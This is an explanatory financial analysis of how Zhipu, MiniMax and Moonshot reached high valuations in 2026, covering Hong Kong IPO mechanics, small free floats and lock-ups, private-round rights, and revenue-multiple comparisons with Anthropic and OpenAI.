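Anyone who wanted to bet on Chinese language models through the stock market had few choices. Zhipu and MiniMax did little besides develop models. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also develop them, but they earn most of their money from shopping, games or advertising, so even a very successful model would make only a small difference to their profits.

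A scarcity of shares can make a price rise much larger once many people want to buy, but it doesn't explain why they want to. In National Business Daily's *跻身“万亿俱乐部”* (2026), the economist Pan Helin put scarcity first among the causes of Zhipu's rise. But Zhipu's shares were just as scarce on 8 January, when CICC was supporting the price, and still scarce in early February, when the price fell back to about HK$224 from a high of at least HK$262 in the weeks after the listing.

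On 20 February, the first session after the Lunar New Year holiday, investors appeared to be selling shares in large technology companies to buy Zhipu and MiniMax. Alibaba fell by as much as 4.3% and Tencent by as much as 2.8%, Cha reported in *Chinese AI start-ups surge after holiday in rotation from Big Tech*. Billy Leung, a strategist at the fund company Global X, told Cha that money was moving into "pure AI names".

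Both halves of this explanation are plausible. The large companies were spending heavily to attract users to their AI apps, and investors were unsure whether the spending would pay off. Bloomberg Intelligence expected Alibaba and Meituan to give away about $870 million in consumer incentives over the holiday. The week before, regulators had also summoned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and others and told them to rein in such promotions. Meanwhile, Morgan Stanley, Jefferies and UBS had just begun recommending MiniMax's shares.

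But share prices alone cannot prove that the same investors sold Alibaba and bought Zhipu. Every sale has a buyer, so a falling price means that buyers were willing to pay less, whatever the sellers did with their money. Alibaba could have fallen because of the regulators and Zhipu could have risen for an unrelated reason, the release of GLM-5. Proving the link would require trading records, and Cha's evidence was one day's prices and strategists' opinions.

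Investors could also have made such a move in the previous week, even though the Hang Seng Tech Index was flat. Alibaba and Tencent are so much larger than Zhipu that investors could have sold a tiny fraction of their shares in the two companies, hardly affecting the index, and raised enough money to push up Zhipu's price.

### Stock Connect and the Hang Seng indices

Stock Connect lets investors in mainland China buy eligible Hong Kong shares through their own stock exchanges, so a company can gain many new buyers when its shares are added. Joining a major index has a similar effect, because funds that track the index must buy the shares whatever they cost.

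National Business Daily reported that Zhipu had joined both Stock Connect and the Hang Seng Tech Index by 22 June, but did not say when. Pan considered the expected buying from the mainland another cause of Zhipu's rise. However, he was explaining a share price of HK$2,410, more than three times the price on 20 February, so his comments are not evidence that either event mattered in the winter.

The hope of entry into Stock Connect or an index could have raised prices in February, because speculators can buy months in advance if they think that mainland investors will later pay more. Mainland investors and index funds could affect the price directly only after entry. The press accounts of the February jumps quoted here pointed to new models, analysts' recommendations and Zhipu's plans for a Shanghai listing, and none named Stock Connect or an index as a cause.

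### How the listed rivals affected Moonshot's price

MiniMax and Zhipu listed in January, becoming the first publicly traded Chinese companies similar to Moonshot. Investors valuing Moonshot could then compare it with two companies that had daily share prices. The listings also showed that a company like Moonshot could go public, which would eventually give its investors a way to sell their shares.

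A made-up example shows how this could raise the price. Suppose an investor wants a return of 25% a year and expects Moonshot to list in two years, with an even chance of being worth either as much as its rivals are today or $5 billion. If the rivals are worth $13 billion each, the average outcome is $9 billion. Dividing that by 1.25 twice gives $5.8 billion as the most the investor should pay. If the rivals are worth $31 billion each, the average outcome is $18 billion and the most the investor should pay is $11.5 billion. The investor would pay twice as much for Moonshot without learning anything new about its business.

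The actual prices only partly fit this pattern. The next table compares Moonshot's valuation with the average valuation of its two rivals on the nearest available date.

| Moonshot's valuation | Zhipu and MiniMax, average | Moonshot as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| $4.3 billion, 31 December | $6.6 billion at the offer prices | 66% |
| $4.8 billion, 19 January | about $13 billion on 12 January | 36% |
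| $10 billion, 17 February | about $31 billion on 16 February | 32% |
| $18 billion, 14 March | about $35 billion, the middle of Bloomberg's range | 51% |

The first two rows don't fit the theory well. Zhipu and MiniMax doubled in value within days of listing, but a week later Moonshot was reportedly about to accept a valuation only $500 million higher than in December. Investors may have agreed to those terms before the listings, or may have wanted to see whether the rivals' share prices would last.

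The February figure fits better, because Moonshot opened its talks in late January, after the two listings. Even at $10 billion, Moonshot looked cheap next to companies worth more than $29 billion, a comparison Bloomberg made at the time. But Moonshot had also released Kimi K2.5 in late January, so investors excited about the model would have approached it at the same time as investors who had been watching Zhipu's shares. It is therefore impossible to tell from the order of events which of the two drew investors in, especially as it isn't known when the backers settled on $10 billion.

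Moonshot's valuation rose by 80% between February and March, while its rivals' rose much less or hardly at all, so their share prices can't fully explain the increase. The best explanation is sales, since Moonshot's reported ARR passed $100 million in early March. MiniMax had announced an ARR of over $150 million on 2 March, and its market value of $30–40 billion was 200 to 267 times that. The same multiples would value Moonshot at $20–27 billion. The $18 billion valuation was somewhat lower, as one would expect for shares that are hard to sell.

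Moonshot had probably also become more likely to list its shares, and investors pay more if they expect to sell sooner. In the made-up example, if rivals are valued at $35 billion, a 60% chance of matching that valuation after one year would justify a price of about $18 billion. Less than two weeks after Bloomberg reported the $18 billion talks, it emerged that Moonshot was considering a listing in Hong Kong.

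Anyone who bought for that reason was taking two further risks. Beijing tightened its control over overseas listings, and by June Moonshot was dismantling its offshore ownership structure so that it could list in Hong Kong, according to The Next Web. The rivals' share prices might also fall before Moonshot listed. Moonshot's listing would make shares in Chinese model developers less scarce, which could lower the rivals' prices if scarcity had helped to push them up.

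## How did so few tradable shares set such high market values?

On 20 February 2026, Zhipu's share price was HK$725, but investors could freely trade only about 17 million shares. Those shares were worth about HK$12.6 billion ($1.6 billion), while the whole company was worth about HK$323 billion ($41 billion) at the same price. MiniMax had a similar number of tradable shares, a little over 5% of its total. Most other shareholders had agreed not to sell for at least six months or were legally barred from doing so, so they could not sell even if they thought the price was far too high.

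### How the companies sold their shares

A company listing in Hong Kong usually announces a price range, collects orders and then sets the final price. MiniMax offered 25.4 million shares at HK$151 to HK$165 each and sold them at the top of the range. Zhipu set a fixed price of HK$116.20, so strong demand could not raise it.

Cornerstone investors agree to buy shares before the sale opens, which makes the sale more likely to succeed but also takes those shares out of trading. Zhipu sold 25.7 million of the 37.4 million shares it offered, or 68.6%, to cornerstones, according to its allotment results. One fund, closely associated with an existing shareholder, bought 32% of the offering. MiniMax's cornerstones committed HK$2.72 billion, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times*, and bought about 16.5 million shares at HK$165.

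The rest goes to other institutions and to the Hong Kong public. Both companies first set aside only 5% of the sale for the public. Zhipu had to move shares from the institutions to the public if public orders reached a certain level. Orders far exceeded that level, so the public's portion rose from 1.9 million shares to 7.5 million, or 20% of the sale.

Institutions ordered 15 times as many Zhipu shares as were first set aside for them. For MiniMax, the figure was more than 70 times, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Edge Singapore, but it excludes cornerstone investors. If Zhipu's figure includes them, excluding them would raise it to about 52 times and narrow the gap.

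MiniMax also had an option to enlarge its sale by 15% before trading began. It used the option in full, which brought the total to 29.2 million shares.

Banks usually sell about 15% more shares than the company has issued, which is called over-allotment. This leaves the bank owing shares. If the market price falls to the offer price or below, the bank buys the shares it owes on the exchange, which supports the price. If the price rises, the company issues those shares to the bank at the offer price.

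CICC managed this for both listings. On the first day, it bought about HK$84 million of Zhipu shares, which helped hold up the price of a company valued at HK$51 billion. CICC had resold them all by 2 February, at prices from HK$190.70 to HK$262, according to a Zhipu filing. Zhipu then issued 5.6 million extra shares, the same number it had moved from the institutions to the public.

MiniMax's shares rose so quickly that the banks used their option to buy extra shares from the company on the first day of trading. CICC had borrowed 4.4 million shares from MiniMax Matrix Limited to give to buyers, and it replaced them with newly issued shares, according to GMT8 Press' *MINIMAX-WP(00100): Exercising all the excess rights issue* (2026).

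The last step is the lock-up, the period in which certain owners may not sell. Zhipu's cornerstone investors had to keep their shares until 7 July 2026. Everyone who had owned shares before the listing had to wait until 7 January 2027, because Chinese law bars them from selling for a year. The exchange's rules alone would have let two of Zhipu's leading backers, Legend Capital and Meituan, sell after six months. Together they owned 44.3 million shares, more than twice as many as investors could trade.

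MiniMax is registered in the Cayman Islands, and its earlier investors had shorter lock-ups. Huxiu reported that 46.44% of its shares would become tradable on 9 July and another 12.44% in October.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | HK$116.20, fixed in advance | HK$165, top of the range |
| Shares sold before over-allotment | 37.4 million | 29.2 million |
| Over-allotment | 5.6 million | 4.4 million |
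| Total sold | 43.0 million | 33.6 million |
| Bought by cornerstones | 25.7 million | about 16.5 million |
| Freely tradable | 17.4 million | about 17.1 million |
| All shares in the company | 445.8 million | 313.6 million |
| Tradable portion | 3.9% | about 5.4% |

### How strong was the public's demand?

The public applied for 2.17 billion Zhipu shares, 1,159 times the number the company had first set aside for public investors and almost five times the number that existed in total. Applicants knew they would get only a small fraction of what they asked for, so many asked for far more than they wanted.

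The next table shows how this worked, using four of the sizes of application listed in Zhipu's allotment results.

| Shares requested | Cost at the offer price | Applicants | Average shares received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | HK$11,620 | 92,859 | 5 |
| 10,000 | HK$1.16 million | 7,925 | 62 |
| 100,000 | HK$11.6 million | 2,340 | 243 |
| 935,500 | HK$108.7 million | 291 | 1,300 |

An investor had to apply for HK$11.6 million worth of shares to receive about 240, valued at HK$28,000. Nearly half of all applicants asked for the minimum of 100 shares, and only one in twenty of them received any.

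The 14,826 applicants who asked for at least 50,000 shares were 7% of the applicants but accounted for 76% of the shares requested. If every applicant had asked for 100 shares, the public's portion would have been subscribed 11 times instead of 1,159. Some applicants wanted more than 100 shares, so real demand was between those figures.

Applicants could apply for so many shares because brokers lent them the money. Anyone applying through a broker had to pay upfront only what the broker required. The loans lasted a few days and carried little risk for brokers, since most of the money would come straight back.

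Borrowing greatly increased the orders for MiniMax's shares. Orders placed with borrowed money exceeded HK$253.3 billion, according to Jiemian's *MiniMax IPO draws 1,209 times subscription in retail offering*, which cited data from the broker Futu. The shares first set aside for the public were worth HK$209 million at the top price. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the ratio of 1,209 in the early headlines, so that ratio appears to count only borrowed orders. The final ratio of about 1,837 implies total orders of roughly HK$385 billion, about two-thirds of them borrowed.

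Caixin's *MiniMax’s Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026) reports roughly 420,000 applicants. On average, each would have applied for about HK$900,000 of shares, although the minimum application cost HK$3,333.

Zhipu's first day of trading is the best evidence that the ratios overstated demand. CICC bought hundreds of thousands of shares at or just below HK$116.20, which it could not have done if people had wanted another 2 billion at that price. The sale was still popular, with more than 200,000 people applying and institutions ordering many times the number of shares available.

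### How much of each company could investors trade?

A company's free float is the number of its shares that investors can trade. Zhipu sold 43.0 million shares, including the over-allotment, and cornerstone investors bought 25.7 million of them. That left a free float of 17.4 million out of 445.8 million total shares, or 3.9%. The total is higher than the 440 million used earlier because it includes the over-allotment. For the same reason, Caixin Global valued the company at HK$51.8 billion at the offer price rather than HK$51 billion.

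MiniMax had 313.6 million shares before it issued new ones in July, according to its *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate*. Subtracting the cornerstone investors' 16.5 million shares from the 33.6 million sold leaves a free float of 17.1 million. At the 20 February price of HK$970 a share, the float was worth about HK$16.6 billion and the whole company about HK$304 billion.

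Zhipu's allotment results also give a "public float" of 46.73%, about twelve times the free float, because public float includes shares that outside investors hold but cannot yet sell. The exchange required a public float of only 10% of Zhipu's H shares, the class that can trade in Hong Kong, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026). About half of the company's shares were not H shares, so their owners could not have sold them on the exchange even without a lock-up.

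Zhipu warned investors that ownership was so concentrated that even a small amount of trading could move the price sharply. At HK$725 a share, an order for HK$1 billion of stock would have covered 8% of the tradable shares but only 0.3% of the company. On 20 February, the share price rose by about HK$210, which added HK$3.6 billion to the value of the tradable shares and about HK$94 billion to Zhipu's market value.

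Any company's market value applies the latest share price to all its shares, even though the owners might not all be able to sell at that price. At most large companies, though, owners who think the price is too high can sell at least some of their shares, which pushes the price down. The owners of more than 90% of the shares in Zhipu and MiniMax could not do this.

### Why a small float can raise the price

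The economist Edward Miller argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) that optimists set a share's price when investors disagree about its value and pessimists cannot easily bet against it. The usual way to bet against a share is short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

Suppose that 1,000 investors would each buy up to 50,000 Zhipu shares. Their estimates of what a share is worth are spread evenly from HK$100 to HK$900, with an average of HK$500. Just 340 of them can buy all 17 million tradable shares, so the 340 most optimistic outbid everyone else, and the price settles at the lowest estimate among them, about HK$628. The other 660 think that is too expensive, but they can only stay out.

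If pessimists could borrow and sell 8 million shares, buyers would have to take 25 million in total. That would require 500 investors, and the price would fall to HK$500. Doubling the float to 34 million shares without any short selling would lower the price to HK$356. More disagreement would raise the price. If estimates ranged from zero to HK$1,000, the average would still be HK$500, but the price with the original float would be HK$660.

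*Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) adds the hope of reselling to Miller's argument. Suppose two groups of investors agree that a share is worth HK$500 today. They expect news next month to make one group value it at HK$600 and the other at HK$400, but they do not know which group will be more optimistic. If either group can afford the whole float, the optimists will set next month's price at HK$600. Investors will therefore pay almost HK$600 now, although none thinks the share is worth more than HK$500.

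With a larger float, the optimists cannot buy every share, so the price has to be low enough to attract the other group too, and the extra HK$100 disappears. The model therefore predicts that shares with a small float will be more expensive, change hands more often and have larger price swings. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong wanted to explain American internet shares of the late 1990s, when about a fifth of a newly listed company's shares were typically tradable. For Zhipu and MiniMax, the proportion was only about a quarter of that.

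The model also predicts that the price will fall when a lock-up ends, even though everyone knows the date in advance. Investors disagree about how many shares insiders will sell. Before the date, the price mostly reflects the views of those who expect little selling, and some of them turn out to be wrong.

### How large is the effect?

Share prices usually fall only slightly when lock-ups end. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Field and Hanka, 2001) covers 1,948 American lock-ups that ended between 1988 and 1997. Prices fell by an average of 1.5% relative to the market over three days, and by more at companies backed by venture capital. Trading volume rose permanently by about 40%. The average price fall is far too small to account for a six-fold rise, although few of the American companies would have had floats as small as Zhipu's.

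Much larger errors are possible. Lamont and Thaler described a famous example in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003). In March 2000, the American company 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least as much as one and a half Palm shares.

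After the first day of trading, Palm cost $95 a share and 3Com cost $82. Those prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable company with plenty of cash, was worth about minus $22 billion. Palm's price was clearly too high compared with 3Com's, but very few investors could borrow Palm shares to sell. There was no equally simple check on the price of Zhipu or MiniMax, because no other listed share gave investors a claim on the same business.

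### What would show whether this happened in Hong Kong?

Investors disagreed about how much Zhipu was worth. In April, Morgan Stanley's price target was HK$560 and JPMorgan's was HK$950, though both banks recommended the shares. Investors as a whole probably disagreed even more.

Short selling was probably hard too. Hong Kong allows it only in shares on an approved list, and only if the seller has arranged to borrow them first. Investors with locked-up shares usually cannot lend them, so most of the shares available to borrow would have had to come from a float of about 17 million. Short selling was also dangerous, since someone who shorted Zhipu at HK$402 on 12 February would have lost 80% of the position's initial value by 20 February.

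The cost of borrowing shares would be the best evidence for or against Miller's explanation. If investors could borrow Zhipu shares in February for 1% a year, the explanation would be weak, because pessimists could have bet against the company cheaply. A cost of 50% a year would suggest that many people wanted to sell short and could not find enough shares. Someone who thought Zhipu was worth HK$400 when it traded at HK$725 could hope to make 45% by selling short, but borrowing the shares for a year at 50% would wipe out the profit.

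Short interest, the number of shares that investors have borrowed and sold, is harder to interpret. A low figure could mean that few investors thought the price was too high, or that pessimists could not find shares to borrow. The cost of borrowing shares helps distinguish between the two. High short interest with low borrowing costs would be evidence against Miller's explanation, because pessimists would then be influencing the price.

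Turnover should be compared with the float, not with all the company's shares. Trading of 3.5 million Zhipu shares in a day would be less than 1% of the company but a fifth of the float. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong's model predicts very high turnover in February and March and much lower turnover after the lock-ups ended. But big news also makes people trade more, so high turnover on the day of a model release would be weak evidence for their explanation.

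The lock-up expiries in July offer a better test, because Zhipu's float was due to grow about 2.5-fold and MiniMax's almost ten-fold. If small floats had inflated both prices, MiniMax's shares should have fallen further than Zhipu's as July approached or soon after. News about either company in those weeks could easily move its price more than the expiry did, so investors would have to allow for that too.

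### Private valuations have a similar problem

Moonshot was private and had no free float, but its headline valuations also applied the price of a few shares, about 7% of the total in February, to the whole company. Pessimists have even less influence on a private company's price, because they can decline to invest but can't sell the shares short.

Investors in private rounds also often receive rights that other shareholders lack. If the company is sold cheaply, for example, they commonly get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Such rights make the new shares worth more than the ordinary ones, but the post-money valuation is calculated as if all shares were worth the same.

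Suppose a start-up has an even chance of ending up worth $1.6 billion or $100 million, so its average value is $850 million. An investor buys a tenth of it, with the right to be repaid first. In the good outcome, the stake is worth $160 million. In the bad one, the investor takes the entire $100 million. The stake is therefore worth $130 million on average, and if the investor pays that much, the headline valuation will be $1.3 billion, 53% more than the company is worth.

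Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) found errors of about this size in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*. They used legal filings to estimate the value of each class of shares in 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. On average, the reported valuations were 48% too high, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. Accounting for the special rights brought almost half of the companies below $1 billion.

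If Moonshot's $18 billion valuation was overstated by the same 48%, the company was worth about $12 billion. This figure is only an illustration, because Moonshot did not publish the rights its investors received. MiniMax's market value was not overstated in this way, because its preferred shares had converted to ordinary shares when it listed.

Special rights affect the level of Moonshot's valuation more than its rise. If investors had similar rights in December and March, both valuations would be too high by a similar proportion, and Moonshot would still have become about four times as valuable. The rise would be overstated only if later investors had paid a higher price in return for stronger rights.

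### Did the small floats cause the rise?

A small float can make a share price react more strongly to good news, but investors still need a reason to buy. The two listings suggest that float alone did not set the price. MiniMax's tradable portion was at least as large as Zhipu's on its first day, but its shares more than doubled while Zhipu's rose 13%.

Zhipu's share price more than doubled in the week of 9 February, but not because the supply of tradable shares shrank. The over-allotment shares started trading that Monday. They went to investors who had agreed to receive their shares late and whom Zhipu did not name. If those investors were free to sell, the float grew by almost half, from 11.7 million shares to 17.4 million. If they were cornerstone investors, who could not sell until July, the float stayed the same. Zhipu also launched GLM-5 and raised its prices for customers that week,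 which explains the timing much better.

The float could still have had a large effect on how far the price rose. If investors became more hopeful about Zhipu after GLM-5, the most hopeful needed to buy only a few million shares to set a new price for the whole company. If its early backers had been free to sell at four or five times the offer price, some probably would have, and the same news might have raised the price much less.

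By June, Zhipu was worth about five times as much as MiniMax, although both companies still had tiny floats. Huxiu's Zhang Beibei argued that month that much of the gap came from Zhipu's stronger position with business customers, and some from the far larger number of MiniMax shares that would soon become tradable.

Zhipu's sale of new shares in July suggests that its high price did not depend entirely on its tiny float. It planned to sell 19.8 million shares at HK$1,588, 13% below the market price, according to Public Technologies' *Knowledge Atlas Technology plans placement of 19,780,000 new H shares* (2026). That was more shares than its entire float in February, at more than twice February's price. MiniMax, by contrast, sold 35.6 million new shares that month at HK$268, about 80% below its March high.

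## How did the rises compare with those of US companies?

Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot became four to six times as valuable between December 2025 and March 2026, while Anthropic's valuation roughly doubled and OpenAI's rose by about 70%. But the American companies gained far more in dollars. Anthropic alone added $197 billion, almost two and a half times as much as the three Chinese companies together. Investors also paid much more relative to revenue for the Chinese companies, at 160 times annualised revenue or more, compared with about 20 times for Anthropic and 36 times for OpenAI.

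### The figures for December and March

The March figures for Zhipu and MiniMax are their rounded market values on 26 March, and Moonshot's is the valuation under discussion that month. Anthropic (2026) announced its valuation on 12 February, and OpenAI (2026) on 31 March.

| Company | December 2025 | March 2026 | Rise | Added | ARR | Value divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $6.6 billion (offer price) | $40 billion | about 510% | $33 billion | $250 million | 160 |
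| MiniMax | $6.5 billion (offer price) | $40 billion | about 510% | $33 billion | over $150 million | up to 267 |
| Moonshot | $4.3 billion | $18 billion | about 320% | $14 billion | over $100 million | up to 180 |
| Anthropic | $183 billion | $380 billion | 108% | $197 billion | $19 billion | 20 |
| OpenAI | about $500 billion | $852 billion | about 70% | about $352 billion | $24 billion | 36 |

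Anthropic's December valuation comes from Fortune (2026). OpenAI's is less certain. The table uses the $500 billion that press reports gave for a sale of employees' shares in October 2025, because the price from its previous funding round was nine months old by December. That round, in March 2025, valued OpenAI at $300 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). Measured from $300 billion, OpenAI's rise would be 184%, still much less than any of the Chinese companies'.

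xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no comparable figure because it belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that SpaceX was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion for its June listing, but that valuation also covered its rocket and satellite businesses.

Part of the rise in the US companies' valuations was new cash. Without the $30 billion that investors had just put in, Anthropic's valuation was $350 billion, 91% more than in December. OpenAI's was $730 billion without its $122 billion, or 46% more. OpenAI had not yet received all of that money, because $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon had promised depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Zhipu and MiniMax raised hardly any new money between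 their listings and late March, so almost all of their rise came from higher share prices.

A valuation can rise because sales grow or because investors pay more for each dollar of sales. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its multiple (valuation divided by sales) was about 20 at both dates, so its sales grew about as fast as its valuation. Zhipu's API sales probably grew about 3.4-fold over the same months, but its multiple also rose, from about 90 to 160. MiniMax did not publish annualised revenue for December, but its valuation at the offer price was about 82 times its 2025 revenue, and that multiple had roughly tripled by March.

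### What the multiples hide

Companies count revenue in different ways. 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* notes that ARR can mean annual recurring revenue, which traditionally covered steady subscriptions, or annual run rate, which scales up all recent revenue, including one-off projects. Anthropic uses annual run rate, while Zhipu and MiniMax have not made clear which they mean. Adding a year of Zhipu's installation revenue, which its March figure left out, would lower its multiple from 160 to about 120.

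Sales through partners also make revenue figures harder to compare. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $20, the developer might report either $100 or $80. An August article in Fortune (2026) cautioned that OpenAI and Anthropic may not calculate their annual rates the same way. Anthropic's figures were consistent with the accounts it later published, which showed revenue of $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of $18.9 billion.

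Growth matters more than these definitions, because a high multiple falls quickly if sales keep growing fast. Under the earlier assumptions of a 15% yearly return for five years and a final value of 10 times sales, Anthropic had to grow 32% a year from its ARR, to about $76 billion in revenue, to justify its March valuation. OpenAI had to grow 48% a year, and the three Chinese companies 100–120%. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue had already reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026.

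The next table divides the companies' March valuations by their sales a few months later. The sales figures for Zhipu and MiniMax come from their own results, as reported by 晚点LatePost. Moonshot's and Anthropic's are based on Sacra's estimates, and OpenAI's comes from a Financial Times report relayed by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

| Company | Later ARR | Growth since February or March | March value divided by later ARR |
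|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | about $1 billion (August) | up to 10-fold | 18 |
| Zhipu | $1.6 billion (August) | 6.4-fold | 25 |
| MiniMax | over $800 million (August) | about 5-fold | up to 50 |
| Anthropic | $65 billion (July) | 3.4-fold | 6 |
| OpenAI | $50 billion (September) | 2.1-fold | 17 |

With hindsight, the Chinese companies' valuations look much less extreme. An investor who bought into Moonshot at $18 billion paid about as much per dollar of later sales as an OpenAI investor did, and Zhipu was only somewhat more expensive. Anthropic was by far the cheapest of the five. Nobody could have known these results in March. OpenAI's figure also benefits from an extra month of growth.

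It is also easier to grow quickly from a small base. Adding about $1.35 billion was enough to increase Zhipu's ARR more than six-fold by August. Anthropic added $11 billion in April alone, more than 20 times the combined ARR of the three Chinese companies in March.

Anthropic also kept more of each dollar of sales than Zhipu did. PitchBook (2026) estimated from data on computing that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, its March valuation was about 45 times its yearly gross profit. Zhipu's multiple would be about 850 at its 2025 cloud margin of 18.9%, and nearly 290 at the 56% margin that its later price rises might have produced.

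Margins affect the American valuations as well. According to PitchBook, Anthropic would need gross margins of 40–50% and revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation it reached in May. PitchBook thought the company would be worth 70–81% less if its margin were below 35%.

The small number of tradable shares may have inflated the multiples of Zhipu and MiniMax. It can't be the whole explanation for the Chinese companies' higher multiples, because Moonshot was private, like OpenAI and Anthropic, and its multiple was still five to nine times theirs. The limited supply of shares may have raised Moonshot's multiple indirectly, since its investors were using Hong Kong share prices as a guide.

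### Why did the American companies sell so much more?

In March, OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth $1.23 trillion, about 13 times as much as the three Chinese companies. Their combined annualised sales were $43 billion, about 86 times those of the Chinese companies. Relative to sales, the Chinese companies were therefore valued several times more highly.

Corporate customers account for much of the difference in sales. In its February announcement, Anthropic reported more than 500 customers that each spent over $1 million a year, including some of the largest companies in the United States. Together, those customers were spending at least $500 million a year, about as much as the combined ARR of Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. Anthropic also sold Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so companies could buy it from a supplier they already used. Moonshot was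 still negotiating similar deals with all three in September, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

OpenAI had the larger consumer business, with more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers. More than 40% of its revenue came from businesses. Its API was processing over 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 150 trillion a week. MiniMax's M2.5 processed 2.83 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in late February, and its traffic elsewhere is unlikely to have made up the difference.

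The American companies also charged more. Claude Opus 4.5 cost about eight times as much per output token as Kimi K2.5. If prices had differed by that much across all sales, the 86-fold gap in revenue would mean only about a tenfold gap in tokens sold. The actual gap in tokens was probably larger, because some American models were much cheaper than Opus and many customers paid a fixed subscription.

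By the autumn, competition had begun to push down the prices US companies charged. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, cites Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company attributed a loss of about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts and discounts. That was small compared with the quarter's revenue of $17 billion.

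### How far behind were the Chinese models?

The best Chinese models were months behind the best American ones. In February, GLM-5 came close to Claude Opus 4.5 in Zhipu's own tests, but Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 the week before. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Code Arena's list for building web pages (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*).

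Moonshot came close to the leading American models in July with Kimi K3. The company said K3 beat every model except Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). K3 also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. But the American companies soon moved ahead again. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google's new model third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

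A company whose models are a few months behind can still lose many of its best customers. A bank that pays programmers high salaries has little reason to give them a weaker model to save a few dollars a day, and small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Cheaper models have a better chance with customers who run simple tasks in large volumes.

A model's availability matters as well as its quality. Huxiu reported that on 13 June Anthropic cut off access to Claude Fable 5 outside the United States, and that Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to everyone the same day. This gave foreign programmers who had relied on Claude a reason to try a Chinese model, regardless of how the models ranked. On 18 June, Elon Musk predicted that Chinese models would reach Fable's level in about the first quarter of 2027. Zhipu's Tang Jie replied that it would not take that long.

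### Anthropic's accusation of distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of illicitly using Claude to improve their own models, Bloomberg reported. The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for IPO in Hong Kong* (2026) puts the scale at more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but mistakenly presents the Chinese companies as the victims. Bloomberg's report contains no reply from any of the three companies.

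That much text would have been cheap to obtain. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens, the answers would total 32 billion tokens and cost about $800,000 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.5. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so Claude's answers could not have replaced the rest of the training. But they could have been very useful for teaching skills such as planning a programming task or using tools, for which good examples are expensive to produce.

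If the accusation is true, Moonshot and MiniMax owed some of their apparent efficiency to Anthropic's research spending. Anthropic could remove that advantage by blocking the accounts, and the companies would then have to spend more or fall further behind. Distillation also works better for catching up than for getting ahead. The March valuations depended on the companies eventually earning good profits, and a developer that always follows its rivals will find it hard to charge enough for that.

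The accusation could hurt sales more directly. By September, American officials were scrutinising Moonshot over alleged technology infringement, according to China Money Network. Moonshot was trying to get Kimi onto American cloud services at the time, and a cloud company might well decide that the extra revenue was not worth a dispute with the US government or Anthropic.

It is unclear how much the accusation matters. Anthropic competes with all three companies and gains if customers distrust them. It did not accuse Zhipu in February, yet Zhipu's GLM-5 was at least as good as its Chinese rivals, so a developer could presumably reach that level by other means. Investors also seem to have been untroubled. Moonshot's valuation rose from $10 billion to $18 billion in the weeks around the accusation, although its rapid sales growth may have outweighed any concern.

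### Computing power and American export controls

The American companies could buy far more computing power than any Chinese start-up could. Nolan reported that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Deutscher cites a July report by The Information that put OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter came to about $190 million a day, so Zhipu's entire research budget for 2025 would have covered less than three days of them.

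Despite its money, Anthropic was short of computing power and had to buy some under short-term contracts that cost much more than its long-term ones. This helped push it into an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but it could keep selling. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers in July to serve existing ones, 晚点LatePost reported, because demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its capacity.

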